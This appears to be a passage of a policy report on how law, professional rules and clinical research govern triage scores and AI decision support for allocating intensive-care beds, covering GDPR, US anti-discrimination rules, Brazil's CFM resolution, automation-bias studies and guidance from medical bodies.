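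The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Losing an ICU bed has such effects. Adding up SOFA points on a computer is automated processing whether or not the program counts as AI, so the GDPR could protect Paul where the AI Act does not. The dispute would be over whether the decision rested solely on that calculation.

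| At two in the morning | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| The software assigns the bed, and nobody looks | Yes |
| The doctor sees the list but has no power to change it | Almost certainly |
| The doctor could change the list but approves every one within seconds | Probably, because token human involvement does not count |
| The doctor examines the patients, weighs the score and decides | Probably not |

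In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding about a loan. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital score that nearly always determines who gets the bed, even if a doctor signs off on the decision. The hospital could reply that its own doctor sees the patient and the whole record, whereas a bank sees little beyond the score it buys. The court does not seem to have heard a case on triage.

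If Article 22 does apply, a solely automated decision may use health data only with the patient's explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains safeguards. A patient struggling to breathe can hardly consent freely to a ranking that may deny him a bed. Germany has had no triage statute that could take the place of consent since section 5c was struck down, and section 5c itself required doctors to decide. A German hospital that let software choose on its own would probably be breaking the GDPR, and the hospital, not the doctor on duty, would be responsible.

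Paul could then demand that a person review the decision and that the hospital explain the logic behind it. These rights would be nearly useless to him, because the hospital has up to a month to answer a request and he had two days. The GDPR also stops applying when a person dies, so his relatives would have to rely on German civil law, which usually lets close family see a dead patient's medical file.

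### The United States: finding and reducing unfair treatment

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and so applies to nearly every American hospital. In May 2024 the health department added a rule on decision tools, section 92.210, to its regulations (Federal Register, 2024). CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, a reprint of the code, gives the wording in force in February 2026. A hospital must not discriminate through such a tool on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must also make continuing reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it finds.

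The rule covers more tools than the AI Act does. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the rule also applies to tools without software, such as a paper triage flowchart. The SOFA table and the Pittsburgh points would therefore count.

The duty to search for risky tools has a gap, though. SOFA does not use race or age, so a hospital could conclude that it need not examine SOFA's racial error, the best-documented fault in any triage score. RESP, the ECMO score, uses age, so the hospital would have to examine it. Adding age to SOFA reduces the racial error but would also bring the score under the duty. The general ban on discrimination still covers a tool that the search misses, but somebody has to notice the problem and complain.

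Paul would have a stronger claim here than under the AI Act. His family could argue that the speech points measure his disability, although the hospital would reply that they measure consciousness. The same 2024 regulations also require reasonable modifications for disabled people. An obvious one would be to score Paul against his usual condition, which would take a nurse a few seconds and remove the 2 points. If the hospital refused, the family could go to court or complain to the federal Office for Civil Rights, which handled the 2020 disability complaints about ventilator plans. But the regulations give patients no right to a second doctor or a human decision, and Paul could not demand anything under them if he had come last only because he was sicker than the others.

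The North Carolina Medical Society's *New HHS Rule Strengthens Nondiscrimination Protections* describes the rule's provision on AI and algorithms as a key part of the health department's response to President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the official code, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), still listed the 2024 regulations as the basis for this part in July 2026. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about rules that are neutral on paper but harm one group more than another. SOFA's effect on Black patients is such a case, so federal officials are unlikely to pursue it at present, even if the regulation allows them to.

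### Brazil: the doctor as the person finally responsible

Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine (CFM), which sets professional rules for doctors, approved Resolution 2.454 on 11 February 2026. The Brazilian Medical Association (AMB) guide *Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (2026) calls it the country's first rule devoted to the use of AI in medicine. It applies to every doctor who uses, develops or contracts for AI, in hospitals and in health administration. Its central principle is that AI is a support tool and the doctor remains ultimately responsible for all clinical decisions. Mayer Brown's *Brazilian CFM Issues Resolution on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2026) adds that the resolution sets standards for auditing, monitoring and transparency, and preserves doctors' professional autonomy.

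This seems to give the simplest answer of the four. The doctor who followed the list is answerable for Paul's place on it and cannot blame the software. But in a bed-allocation system such as the one in Minas Gerais, several doctors handle the same request. If the treating doctor saw that a score was wrong but could not change it, holding that doctor finally responsible would blame someone who had no power to decide, so the principle works only if the doctor it names can move the patient up the queue.

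The resolution also came too late for Rebeca Molina. The council published it on 27 February and allowed 180 days for compliance, so it took effect in late August, almost three months after she entered hospital. Systems already in use have to comply too, but only if they use AI, and Minas Gerais has not said whether its score does. A score based on a fixed table of points could produce the same wrong ranking without being covered by the resolution.

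The council's own authority is also a weakness, and the Brazilian law firm Machado Meyer, in *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications*, calls its power over the development, governance and oversight of AI systems questionable. The council can hold doctors to professional rules, but a state health department that buys software is not a doctor, so the resolution may be easier to enforce against the regulating doctor on the night shift than against the officials who chose the system and decided how many doctors would be on duty.

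Patients have to rely on other Brazilian laws for rights they can claim. The data protection law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, and requires the organisation to explain its criteria. But a 2019 amendment removed the requirement that a person carry out the review, so running the same program again might be enough. The constitution makes public bodies liable for harm their staff cause, even without proof of fault, and the state can recover the money from an employee who was at fault. For someone still waiting for a bed, the fastest remedy is a court order for the transfer, which Molina's family tried.

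### Liability for overriding the score

Suppose instead that the night doctor notices the speech points, moves Paul to the top and gives him the bed. One of the other two patients then dies, and the family sues. Under section 5c she would have needed a second specialist to agree. In Germany today, the decision is within her discretion if she can show sound medical reasons, and she has good ones in Paul's case. The AI Act would require that she be able to override a high-risk system, but it does not protect her from a claim for doing so. In Brazil she would be as responsible for overriding the list as for following it.

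American crisis rules have sometimes made it legally riskier to override a rationing policy than to follow it. New Jersey's 2020 directive protected hospitals from prosecution if they followed the state's policy, so a hospital that departed from it lost that protection. Without such a directive, an American court would compare the doctor's conduct with what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Following the hospital's policy would help her defense, but would not settle the case if doing so was an obvious mistake.

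A doctor who follows a bad list can also share the blame with the hospital that adopted it and, increasingly, with the company that made the software. A new EU directive makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault, and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A doctor who overrides a good list is more likely to face the claim alone. Doctors therefore have a reason to follow the list even where the law treats the two choices alike.

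Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by making doctors justify both choices in the same way. Section 5c partly did this, since doctors had to document how they had allocated a bed, not just record the score.

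## What clinicians do when shown a score

The legal rules on AI in medicine depend on doctors disagreeing with a computer when it is wrong. Researchers have tested how often doctors do this, though mostly in diagnosis and drug treatment rather than the allocation of beds. Their results mean little unless they are compared with the decisions of doctors who have no score, since those doctors also make mistakes.

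### Decisions without a score

In France, an intensive-care doctor decides alone whether to admit a patient, without clear guidelines. Sauvage, Guillon and Mamzer interviewed ten of these doctors, with between one and 35 years' experience, in early 2024 for a study published in *BMC Medical Ethics* in 2026. The doctors described considering many criteria and often reaching decisions in unconventional ways. Their judgements were subjective and closely tied to their own moral values, and bias sometimes led to unfair results. ECMO teams described similar inconsistency.

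The intensivists were often uneasy about "grey areas", meaning poorly documented patients who were neither clearly too well nor clearly too sick. They hoped AI would correct their biases and add to their knowledge, but feared it would remove the human side from the decision. A score such as SOFA may help less with these patients than they hoped, because it usually treats a missing value as normal.

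Madeira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *The role of clinical and social criteria in intensive care*, measured bias by asking nine ICU physicians to each read 48 invented patient profiles and admit exactly half. The profiles gave six clinical facts, such as prognosis and the severity of lung failure, along with the patient's gender and race. Clinical facts mattered most. Admission rates ranged from 52.5% to 67.4% for the groups with high clinical scores, and from 13.5% to 37.5% for the others.

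Gender and race also affected the choices. Men had about 1.7 times the odds of admission that women had, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 62%. Black patients had a similar advantage over White patients, even when they were less qualified, and Madeira and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been overcorrecting. Physicians who read 48 profiles that vary by race may guess what the researchers are looking for, so the result might not carry over to a real ward. The study also included only nine physicians, so it is weak evidence of how the profession behaves.

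SOFA's racial error is in the opposite direction, and it is easier to correct than a doctor's bias because the score works the same way in every hospital. A doctor's bias may vary from night to night and can't be detected from a single refusal. This is a good reason to give doctors a score, provided they can still recognise when it is wrong.

### A forecast of what colleagues would do

Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, built a different kind of tool at two Amsterdam hospitals. It estimates what share of a doctor's colleagues would continue life support for a given patient, try it for another week, or withdraw it. The data came from 36 doctors, out of 75 invited, who each decided 25 hypothetical cases, because old records lack many of the factors doctors consider. A statistical model estimated how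 much weight the doctors gave to 12 factors.

The model adds up points for continuing (C) and for a one-week trial (T), and fixes the total for withdrawal at 0. The share of colleagues who would continue is then

e^C / (e^C + e^T + 1).

Suppose Willem, who is 70 and slightly frail, has stopped improving. His doctors expect him to survive with moderate lung damage, mild heart trouble and some neurological disability. Before this illness, he could have expected to live more than five years. The published weights give him 1.85 points for C and 1.38 for T, so the share for C is 6.3 / (6.3 + 4.0 + 1), or 56%. The table shows what happens when one fact changes.

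| Willem | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, might accept future disability | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| The same, but aged 85 | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Aged 70, would most likely find disability unacceptable | 13% | 32% | 55% |

A score that predicts death would give the same answer in the first and last rows, because Willem's view of disability does not change his illness. Researchers could also check that score by counting how many patients like him died, but they can only check the Amsterdam tool against what doctors choose. If the tool shows that 55% of doctors would withdraw treatment, it may be accurate about the doctors, but those doctors may be wrong about what Willem should have.

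The strongest argument for the tool is that it reveals which criteria doctors actually use. Intensivists had told Thoral and colleagues that expected length of stay influenced them, but it had no detectable effect on their choices. Age was the most important factor, ahead of frailty. A department that sees this can discuss whether it wants age to count so much, which it could not do while each doctor decided privately. A doctor working alone at night can also use the tool to check whether colleagues would probably agree.

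A tool fitted to doctors' choices could also entrench a prejudice they share. Germany's triage statute, now void, forbade doctors to use age when allocating scarce beds, but such a tool would bring age back as the expected standard. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that their tool may reinforce majority opinion, so it shows percentages instead of a recommendation. They also cite similar experiments in which the general public was more willing than doctors and nurses to withdraw treatment. Their cases left out the diagnosis, pressure on beds and earlier talks with the family. Four of the researchers own, co-founded or work for the company that developed the technology.

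### When the advice is wrong

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested how clinicians treat sudden lung failure with an AI's help. The 259 clinicians, from nine American states, each worked through nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the AI estimated how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, which need different treatments.

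The researchers deliberately included cases in which the AI was wrong. Half the clinicians saw its wrong predictions. The other half saw a message that the model deferred to them, a design that many researchers propose as a safeguard. These results cover only the predictions that the safeguard would hide, nearly all of which were wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
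| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians did worse with wrong predictions than they did without the AI, an example of automation bias. Withholding those predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Every clinician in that group had ticked a box confirming that the AI might have predicted the disease even when it showed no prediction, yet many seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have it. If triage staff react the same way, withholding an uncertain score could move the patient down the queue.

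Training gives doctors only limited protection against bad advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of doctors who had completed a course in using AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the course lasted 20 hours, and the 44 doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. About 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the answers ChatGPT gave one group. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that this group's reasoning scores were 14 percentage points below the other group's 84.9%. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the gap measures the harm from the bad advice rather than from using AI.

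Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Clinicians could come to trust a triage score in the same way over months of easy cases.

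### When doctors reject or adapt the advice

Doctors did much better in a simulation suite in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 ICU physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher who played the nurse. They chose doses of fluid and of a blood-pressure drug, saw a recommendation presented as an AI's, and then chose again. The researchers had written all the recommendations, and two of the six were unsafe.

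The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are counted. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones. Because safe recommendations were twice as common as unsafe ones, about two in five rejections were of safe advice. In triage, a mistaken override gives the bed to the patient who had less to gain from it.

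Several features of the experiment made the bad advice easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians had no time pressure, and they knew nobody had yet tested the tool on patients in real time. They had also committed to a dose before they saw the advice. A score that ranks a patient one place too low is an error that is harder to notice.

Explanations did not seem to help either. Usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians showed that they looked longer at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but did not spend more time on its explanations. They did not go back to the patient's chart to find out what was wrong.

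In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared a real model's recommendations with doctors' original decisions in old records. The recommendations did better overall, but not in several kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases each, with AI advice on all but one. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance, without seeing the AI's output.

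| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone. When it was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, for example accepting the fluids but changing the drug. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision", and spent longer on the patient as a result. These physicians also did better than those without advice, but that difference could be due to chance. They copied the recommendation exactly about as often when it was poor as when it was good.

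These experiments are the strongest evidence that an imperfect tool can improve a doctor's thinking without replacing it. They apply poorly to deciding who gets the last bed, though, because a doctor can move a drug dose partway towards the advice but has to give the bed to one patient or another. Each doctor in the experiments also had only one patient to consider. In a shortage, a treating doctor has a reason to override even an accurate score to get a bed for their own patient, which is partly why the Pittsburgh policy relies on a triage officer.

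### Errors that look reasonable

Doctors can reject a dangerous dose because they know what a normal dose is, but they have no such standard for checking a forecast of death. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), three ICU clinicians each predicted the outcome of 72 past cases and then reviewed an AI's predictions. The researchers chose the cases so that 33 of the AI's predictions about death within 90 days were wrong.

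The clinicians rated the predictions at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews and objected in the other 34. The 33 wrong predictions accounted for 99 reviews. Even if every objection was to a wrong prediction, the clinicians accepted wrong predictions as defensible in at least 65 of those 99 reviews. In 20 of the 33 cases, at least two of the three clinicians had made the same mistake themselves.

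The clinicians were not necessarily careless. A patient with a 20% risk of death sometimes dies, and nobody reading the chart beforehand could have known. So human review catches errors such as a mistyped result or a disability mistaken for illness, but it can't be relied on to catch a forecast that is plausible and wrong. A score that is slightly too pessimistic about a whole group of patients produces such forecasts, and hospitals have to find those errors in the records of many patients.

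### Where a tool helped

The most encouraging results come from emergency departments. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, studied three American departments in one health system that introduced a machine-learning tool between 2021 and 2023. The tool estimates each patient's risk on arrival of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery, and of hospital admission. Within seconds it recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with an explanation in plain language. The nurse can choose a different level.

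In the six months after the change, nurses put 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%. These patients could often go to a faster service. The median visit shortened from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool, after adjusting for other changes. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without more space or staff.

These are before-and-after figures from pandemic years, when much else was changing, and some of the researchers work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer. Shorter visits don't prove that the nurses ranked patients more accurately. Still, a tool that lets a department treat more people reduces the need to ration, which ranking patients for a fixed number of beds cannot do. Mistakes are also easier to correct in emergency triage, because a patient wrongly placed at level 4 still sees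 a doctor and can be moved up, whereas a patient refused intensive care may not be reassessed in time.

Adding human judgement to a good model does not always improve its predictions. Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues in which triage nurses and a model each predicted which patients would need admission, over 46,912 emergency visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Combining the two was no better than the model alone, perhaps because the nurses had much the same information as the model.

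Showing clinicians a score sometimes changes very little. In the randomised trial reported in *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments*, hospital staff received a warning when an older patient had a high risk of death. The researchers hoped to reduce ICU admissions that would not help the patient. The warnings had no effect on ICU admissions, but fewer patients later returned to hospital.

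### What people want from oversight

A University of Miami pilot survey covered prognostic scores in hospitals, including their use to allocate scarce resources. Of 124 people invited, 40 responded, mostly from medicine and from rich countries, and about 26 answered each detailed question. Most had heard of SOFA but had never used it. The answers are opinions from a small, self-selected group, so they aren't evidence about how oversight works.

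Their clearest view was that somebody should oversee the scores. Only one person favoured having no oversight, and 23 opposed that. Professional associations and government had the most support as overseers, with 23 of 26 people favouring each, while 12 favoured industry. All 26 wanted hospitals to evaluate a score before and during use.

Of 26 respondents, 22 would also hold the system's designers legally responsible, 21 would hold hospital administrators responsible, and 21 would hold individual clinicians responsible. Only five felt strongly about the clinicians, compared with 11 each for the designers and administrators. Of 25 respondents, 22 disagreed that most clinicians are well informed about medical computing tools. If they are right, a rule that makes the clinician the main safeguard relies on knowledge that most clinicians lack.

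### What makes an override real

Clinicians need time to judge properly whether to override a score. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathologists, about 7% of AI consultations led to an error that the pathologist would probably not have made alone. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe, because the pathologists moved closer to the wrong answer. The physicians in London had about seven minutes for each patient. At that pace, a triage officer would need four hours and 40 minutes to review 40 patients, and the Pittsburgh policy calls for two reviews a day.

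The officer could save time by focusing on patients close to the cut-off, where a small correction changes who gets a bed. Reviewing eight such patients would take less than an hour. Someone would still have to check the other patients' data for gross errors, because a mistyped laboratory result can move a patient's score far from the cut-off.

Clinicians also need the authority to override, which Rebeca Molina's family says her doctors in Minas Gerais did not have. In London, junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. A nurse following a script tried to talk each physician out of their decision about one unsafe recommendation. Two physicians who had meant to stop it changed their minds, and both were junior. A junior doctor on a night shift therefore needs a senior colleague who will answer the phone. EU law will require hospitals to give overseers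 the authority to override, but it will not require them to make such a colleague available.

A doctor who overrides a score should have information that the score leaves out. Suppose a score ranks 75 of 100 pairs of patients correctly, and a doctor reverses 20 of the rankings. If 12 of those 20 were wrong, the number ranked correctly rises to 79. If only eight were wrong, it falls to 71. The doctor who notices that Paul has never been able to speak has information that changes what his score means. A doctor who feels that a patient looks stronger than the score suggests may be right, but may also be responding to the patient's gender or race. If doctors wrote down their own judgement before seeing the score, as the London physicians did, it would help to show which kind of override is happening.

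Staff must also be able to override a score as easily as they accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A hospital creates the same problem if it lets staff accept a score with one click but requires a page of reasons to override it. Requiring one sentence of reasons for either choice would avoid this.

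A score can also put social pressure on doctors. If the Amsterdam tool shows that only 9% of colleagues would continue treatment, a doctor who continues has to defend that choice to the other 91%. A hospital can't judge this pressure by asking staff how much they trust the score. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment mostly with nurses, participants reported less trust in the AI's incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

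## What medical and ethics bodies advise

In March 2026 the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), an international society based in the United States, published the most thorough guideline so far, but its panel declined to recommend for or against triage tools. Other bodies took positions, many of them in a hurry in the spring of 2020, and the British body had to amend its advice within five days.

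### Five questions and one recommendation

The SCCM panel wanted to base its advice on evidence instead of expert opinion. According to *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026), its 21 members included doctors, nurses, lawyers, ethicists, respiratory therapists, and patient and family representatives. They used GRADE, a standard method for asking precise questions, gathering the relevant studies and rating certainty in the results from high to very low. The panel asked five questions, one of them in two parts. The reasons below come from *SCCM Guidelines for Allocation of Critical Care Resources*, a trade-press summary.

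| Question | Answer | What the panel found |
|---|---|---|
| Should doctors' judgement replace first come, first served? | No recommendation | No study compared the two directly |
| Should hospitals use a formal triage tool? | No recommendation | Studies mostly tested how well tools predict death |
| Should hospitals transfer ICU patients elsewhere? | No recommendation | One study, not randomised, with no difference in deaths |
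| Should hospitals prepare other areas for ICU patients? | No recommendation | Mostly descriptions, without comparisons |
| Should ICU-trained staff treat patients in those areas? | No recommendation | No direct evidence |
| Should palliative care teams see patients at high risk of dying early? | Yes, conditionally | Possibly shorter stays, with no clear effect on deaths |

The panel gave its second answer despite the many studies of SOFA because it needed to know what happens to patients when a hospital rations with a tool, compared with a hospital that rations without one. Suppose 100 patients compete for 60 beds, and 40 die if staff follow SOFA. If 38 would die when senior doctors use their own judgement, following SOFA leads to two more deaths. If 45 would die, it saves five lives. SOFA's AUROC in that hospital would be the same in both cases, perhaps 0.79, so readers cannot tell from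 it which method saves more lives.

The panel searched the literature only up to November 2023, so it missed SOFA-2, the Rochester simulation and Zhu and colleagues' index. These would probably not have changed the answer, because they also relied on old records. *Proposed intensive care unit triage models lack predictive validity for hospital mortality*, a 2026 cohort study, found that the models did not reliably predict which patients would die in hospital. During the pandemic, Brazil's intensive-care association suggested a triage tool based partly on White's work.

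The evidence for early palliative care was also of very low certainty, but the panel recommended it because it judged that the consultations do little harm and probably bring treatment closer to what patients want. An inaccurate triage tool can deny a patient a bed, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence there. But early palliative care is also connected to rationing, because its stated purpose in the recommendation is to shorten stays, which frees beds for other patients in a shortage. Families could reasonably ask whose interests the consultation serves.

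### What a hospital does without a recommendation

A hospital can use SOFA or refuse to use it and still be consistent with the guideline, because "no recommendation" is not advice against scores. But a hospital with more patients than beds cannot wait for better studies. Without a tool, either its doctors choose or the patients who arrived first keep the beds, and the panel did not choose between these methods either. According to the trade-press summary, doctors' judgement remains central for now.

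CHEST Physician's *Debate weighs use of physiologic scoring systems in crisis standards of care* reports a debate among three specialists at a meeting of the American College of Chest Physicians (CHEST). Chenell Donadee, who directs ICU services at the University of Pittsburgh, called scores practical, consistent and ethically defensible, citing a 2014 CHEST statement that a system with imperfect evidence is better than one with no evidence. Randy Wax, a Canadian intensivist, replied that scores had predicted deaths inaccurately in both the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, and often relied on incomplete data. He thought that hospitals sharing software could quickly build a new score for whatever disease they faced. Naomi George, an emergency and critical care doctor in New Mexico, called crisis standards an unmitigated failure of implementation, but would accept scores if researchers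 made them far more sophisticated before the next surge.

Donadee makes a good case for using scores instead of a lottery, since the simulations show that scores save more lives. The case for using them instead of an experienced doctor's judgement is weaker, because nobody has shown that SOFA leads to better choices. A hospital could still reasonably adopt a score because it is easier to check for bias than unaided judgement, provided that the hospital also records what happens to the patients it refuses. The SCCM panel wants research on how triage tools affect these patients.

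Earlier documents from the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) are more helpful. Its *ICU Admission, Discharge, and Triage Guidelines* suggested taking age, other illnesses and prognosis into account. Its pandemic recommendations, by Fischkoff, Marshall and colleagues, in *Triaging Critical Resources*, asked hospitals to write policies that reflect the values of communities inside and outside the hospital. Hospitals can also start from a government template, ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation Annex*, which helps emergency managers and medical directors add a triage process to their emergency plans. Much therefore depends on local staff. Two hospitals in the same city could fill in the template differently, and one might give a bed to a patient the other would refuse.

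SOFA-2's developers did not offer it as a triage tool. Lobo and colleagues say it still needs testing on new patients in everyday practice and in places with few resources, and they warn that different end-of-life customs may affect its calibration. The most impressive accuracy figure, an AUROC of 0.87 in Ranzani and colleagues' data, does not help with admission decisions because it comes from averaging a patient's score over the whole ICU stay, while a triage officer has only the first few hours of data.

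### ECMO: predictors without a score

The Extracorporeal Life Support Organization (ELSO), which runs the registry behind the RESP score, issued its advice in May 2020. Dao and colleagues report that it put the youngest patients with few or no other illnesses first and gave health-care workers high priority. It suggested excluding patients with severe brain damage or significant other illnesses, and said that an overwhelmed hospital might have to stop offering ECMO altogether. ELSO did not explain the ethical principles behind these priorities or discuss taking an ECMO circuit from one patient to treat another.

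Rabie, Elhazmi and colleagues (2023) used the more formal Delphi method in *Expert consensus statement on venovenous extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*. In this method, experts vote anonymously on draft statements, see the results, and vote again on revised wording. The panel of 22 specialists agreed that no evidence-based score exists for deciding who should get ECMO first in a shortage, with support rising from 71% in the first round to 86% in the second. The panel also advised against using older scores to forecast the outcome of COVID-19 patients on ECMO, and 81% supported this advice. The threshold for strong consensus was 80%, and the percentages match 21 votes, so one vote fewer would have put this advice below it. Rabie and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among experts cannot replace trials.

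The panel rejected scores but said that centres may still use the factors that predict a poor outcome: age, other illnesses and the number of failing organs. It did not say which should count most. Suppose Nina, 38, has diabetes and failing kidneys, and Oscar, 61, was healthy until pneumonia destroyed his lungs. Nina is younger, but Oscar has fewer other illnesses and failing organs. ELSO's advice does not settle the choice either, because neither patient is both young and otherwise healthy. ELSO would give Nina higher priority if she were a nurse, but Dao and colleagues point out that no guidance specifies how much higher.

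Anyone choosing between Nina and Oscar has to weigh age against kidney failure, and a team without a score does so with unwritten weights instead of published ones. The panel was right that letting RESP decide is not yet justified, but its advice leaves centres to consider most of the factors in a score without a consistent way to weigh them.

The panel suggested two ways to limit the resulting variation. If a shortage makes an age limit necessary, a national or regional policy should set it, and a central service can select patients and assign circuits for a whole region. That would make access depend less on who answers the phone, which ECMO clinicians had complained about. Dao and colleagues object to simple age limits as arbitrary, since a fit older patient may have a better chance than a younger one. They would rather link decisions to each patient's predicted survival, which again requires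 a reliable forecast.

The two bodies also differ on long treatment. ELSO had mentioned 21 days, but the Delphi panel advised against stopping because of duration alone, citing patients whose lungs recovered after more than 60 days. It accepted that in a shortage, long treatment combined with the failure of several organs could justify stopping.

### Age limits in Italy and Switzerland

Hospitals in northern Italy ran out of intensive-care beds before anyone had written rules for the pandemic. *Frailty Triage* (Wilkinson, 2020) reports that they began by admitting patients in order of arrival, which meant that people who fell ill later might not get a bed. Some reportedly used age cut-offs. In March 2020 the Italian society of anaesthesia and intensive care, SIAARTI, advised doctors to abandon first come, first served and to favour patients with the best chance of survival and the longest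 life expectancy. It added that an age limit might eventually be necessary. It did not recommend a score. For hard cases, it suggested that doctors get a second opinion, by telephone if necessary.

SIAARTI's suggestion of an age limit drew heavy criticism, although it mostly described what some doctors were already doing. People can at least challenge a rule that is public. In early 2021, SIAARTI and the Italian society of legal medicine published a new document saying that age should be part of an overall assessment, without fixed limits.

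The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences also revised its triage guidance during 2020. The first version, from March, made short-term survival the main criterion and excluded patients over 85 once no beds were left. Later that year the academy dropped the age limits and adopted the Clinical Frailty Scale, which had already drawn criticism in Britain.

### Britain's frailty scale

Frailty is a loss of physical reserve that makes a person more likely to die of an illness that others survive. It varies widely among people of the same age, so it looked like a fairer criterion than age. The Clinical Frailty Scale, which Rio Grande do Norte's bed score also uses, rates patients by what they could do before falling ill and takes staff a minute or two. A higher level means greater frailty, and the version Britain used adds a ninth level for people who are terminally ill.

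On 20 March 2020 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, published rapid advice on critical care. It told hospitals to assess every adult's frailty on admission. Patients scoring below 5 who needed critical care and wanted it would go straight to critical care specialists. For those scoring 5 or more, staff would first discuss with the specialists whether critical care was appropriate. As Wilkinson notes, the advice did not exclude anyone, though it seemed to imply a stricter approach.

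The scale measures how much help a person needs, and someone may need help for reasons unrelated to physical reserve. If Paul, the 58-year-old with cerebral palsy, needed help with all his personal care, he would be at level 7, the same level as an old person who has lost the ability to wash and dress after years of decline. But Paul's need for help has been the same all his life and does little to predict whether he would survive pneumonia.

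Disability groups objected, and lawyers threatened to take NICE to court. On 25 March NICE stated that staff should use the scale only for patients over 65. Younger patients, including those with learning disabilities, autism or cerebral palsy, should have an individual assessment. South Africa's critical care society made a similar change to its own frailty-based rules. *COVID-19, disability and the context of healthcare triage in South Africa* welcomes the South African exception but warns that it uses the term "learning disabilities", which includes intellectual disability in Britain but often does not in South Africa. Some doctors might therefore still apply the scale to people with intellectual disabilities.

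NICE had little evidence about the new disease when it acted. The systematic review *What is the relationship between validated frailty scores and mortality* notes that no study had yet tested the approach in COVID-19 patients. Later studies found a complex relationship between frailty and death, and the review advises doctors not to put too much emphasis on frailty.

Wilkinson, an Oxford ethicist and doctor, defends frailty as a criterion. In a European study of 5,021 intensive-care patients aged 80 or over, about 30% of emergency patients at frailty level 3 died within 30 days, compared with 75% at level 9. Frailty also lowers survival in younger people, and in an American study, half of the intensive-care patients at level 5 or above were under 65. Limiting the scale to older patients protects people like Paul, but it also ignores frailty in younger patients whose survival it does affect.

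Wilkinson argues that staff should assess frailty in every patient referred to intensive care, state openly why it counts, and treat patients with the same prospects alike, whether or not they are frail. If a hospital refuses a frail patient because they have a 25% chance of survival, it should also refuse an athlete with a 25% chance.

Neither the frailty cut-offs nor the SOFA cut-off meets that test. British pandemic guidance from 2009 advised against intensive care for patients with a SOFA above 11 because their predicted death rate was about 90%. No level of frailty comes close to that rate, since 40% of the European patients at level 8 lived for at least 30 days. In the pooled records behind SOFA-2, about 41% of patients with an original SOFA above 11 died in intensive care.

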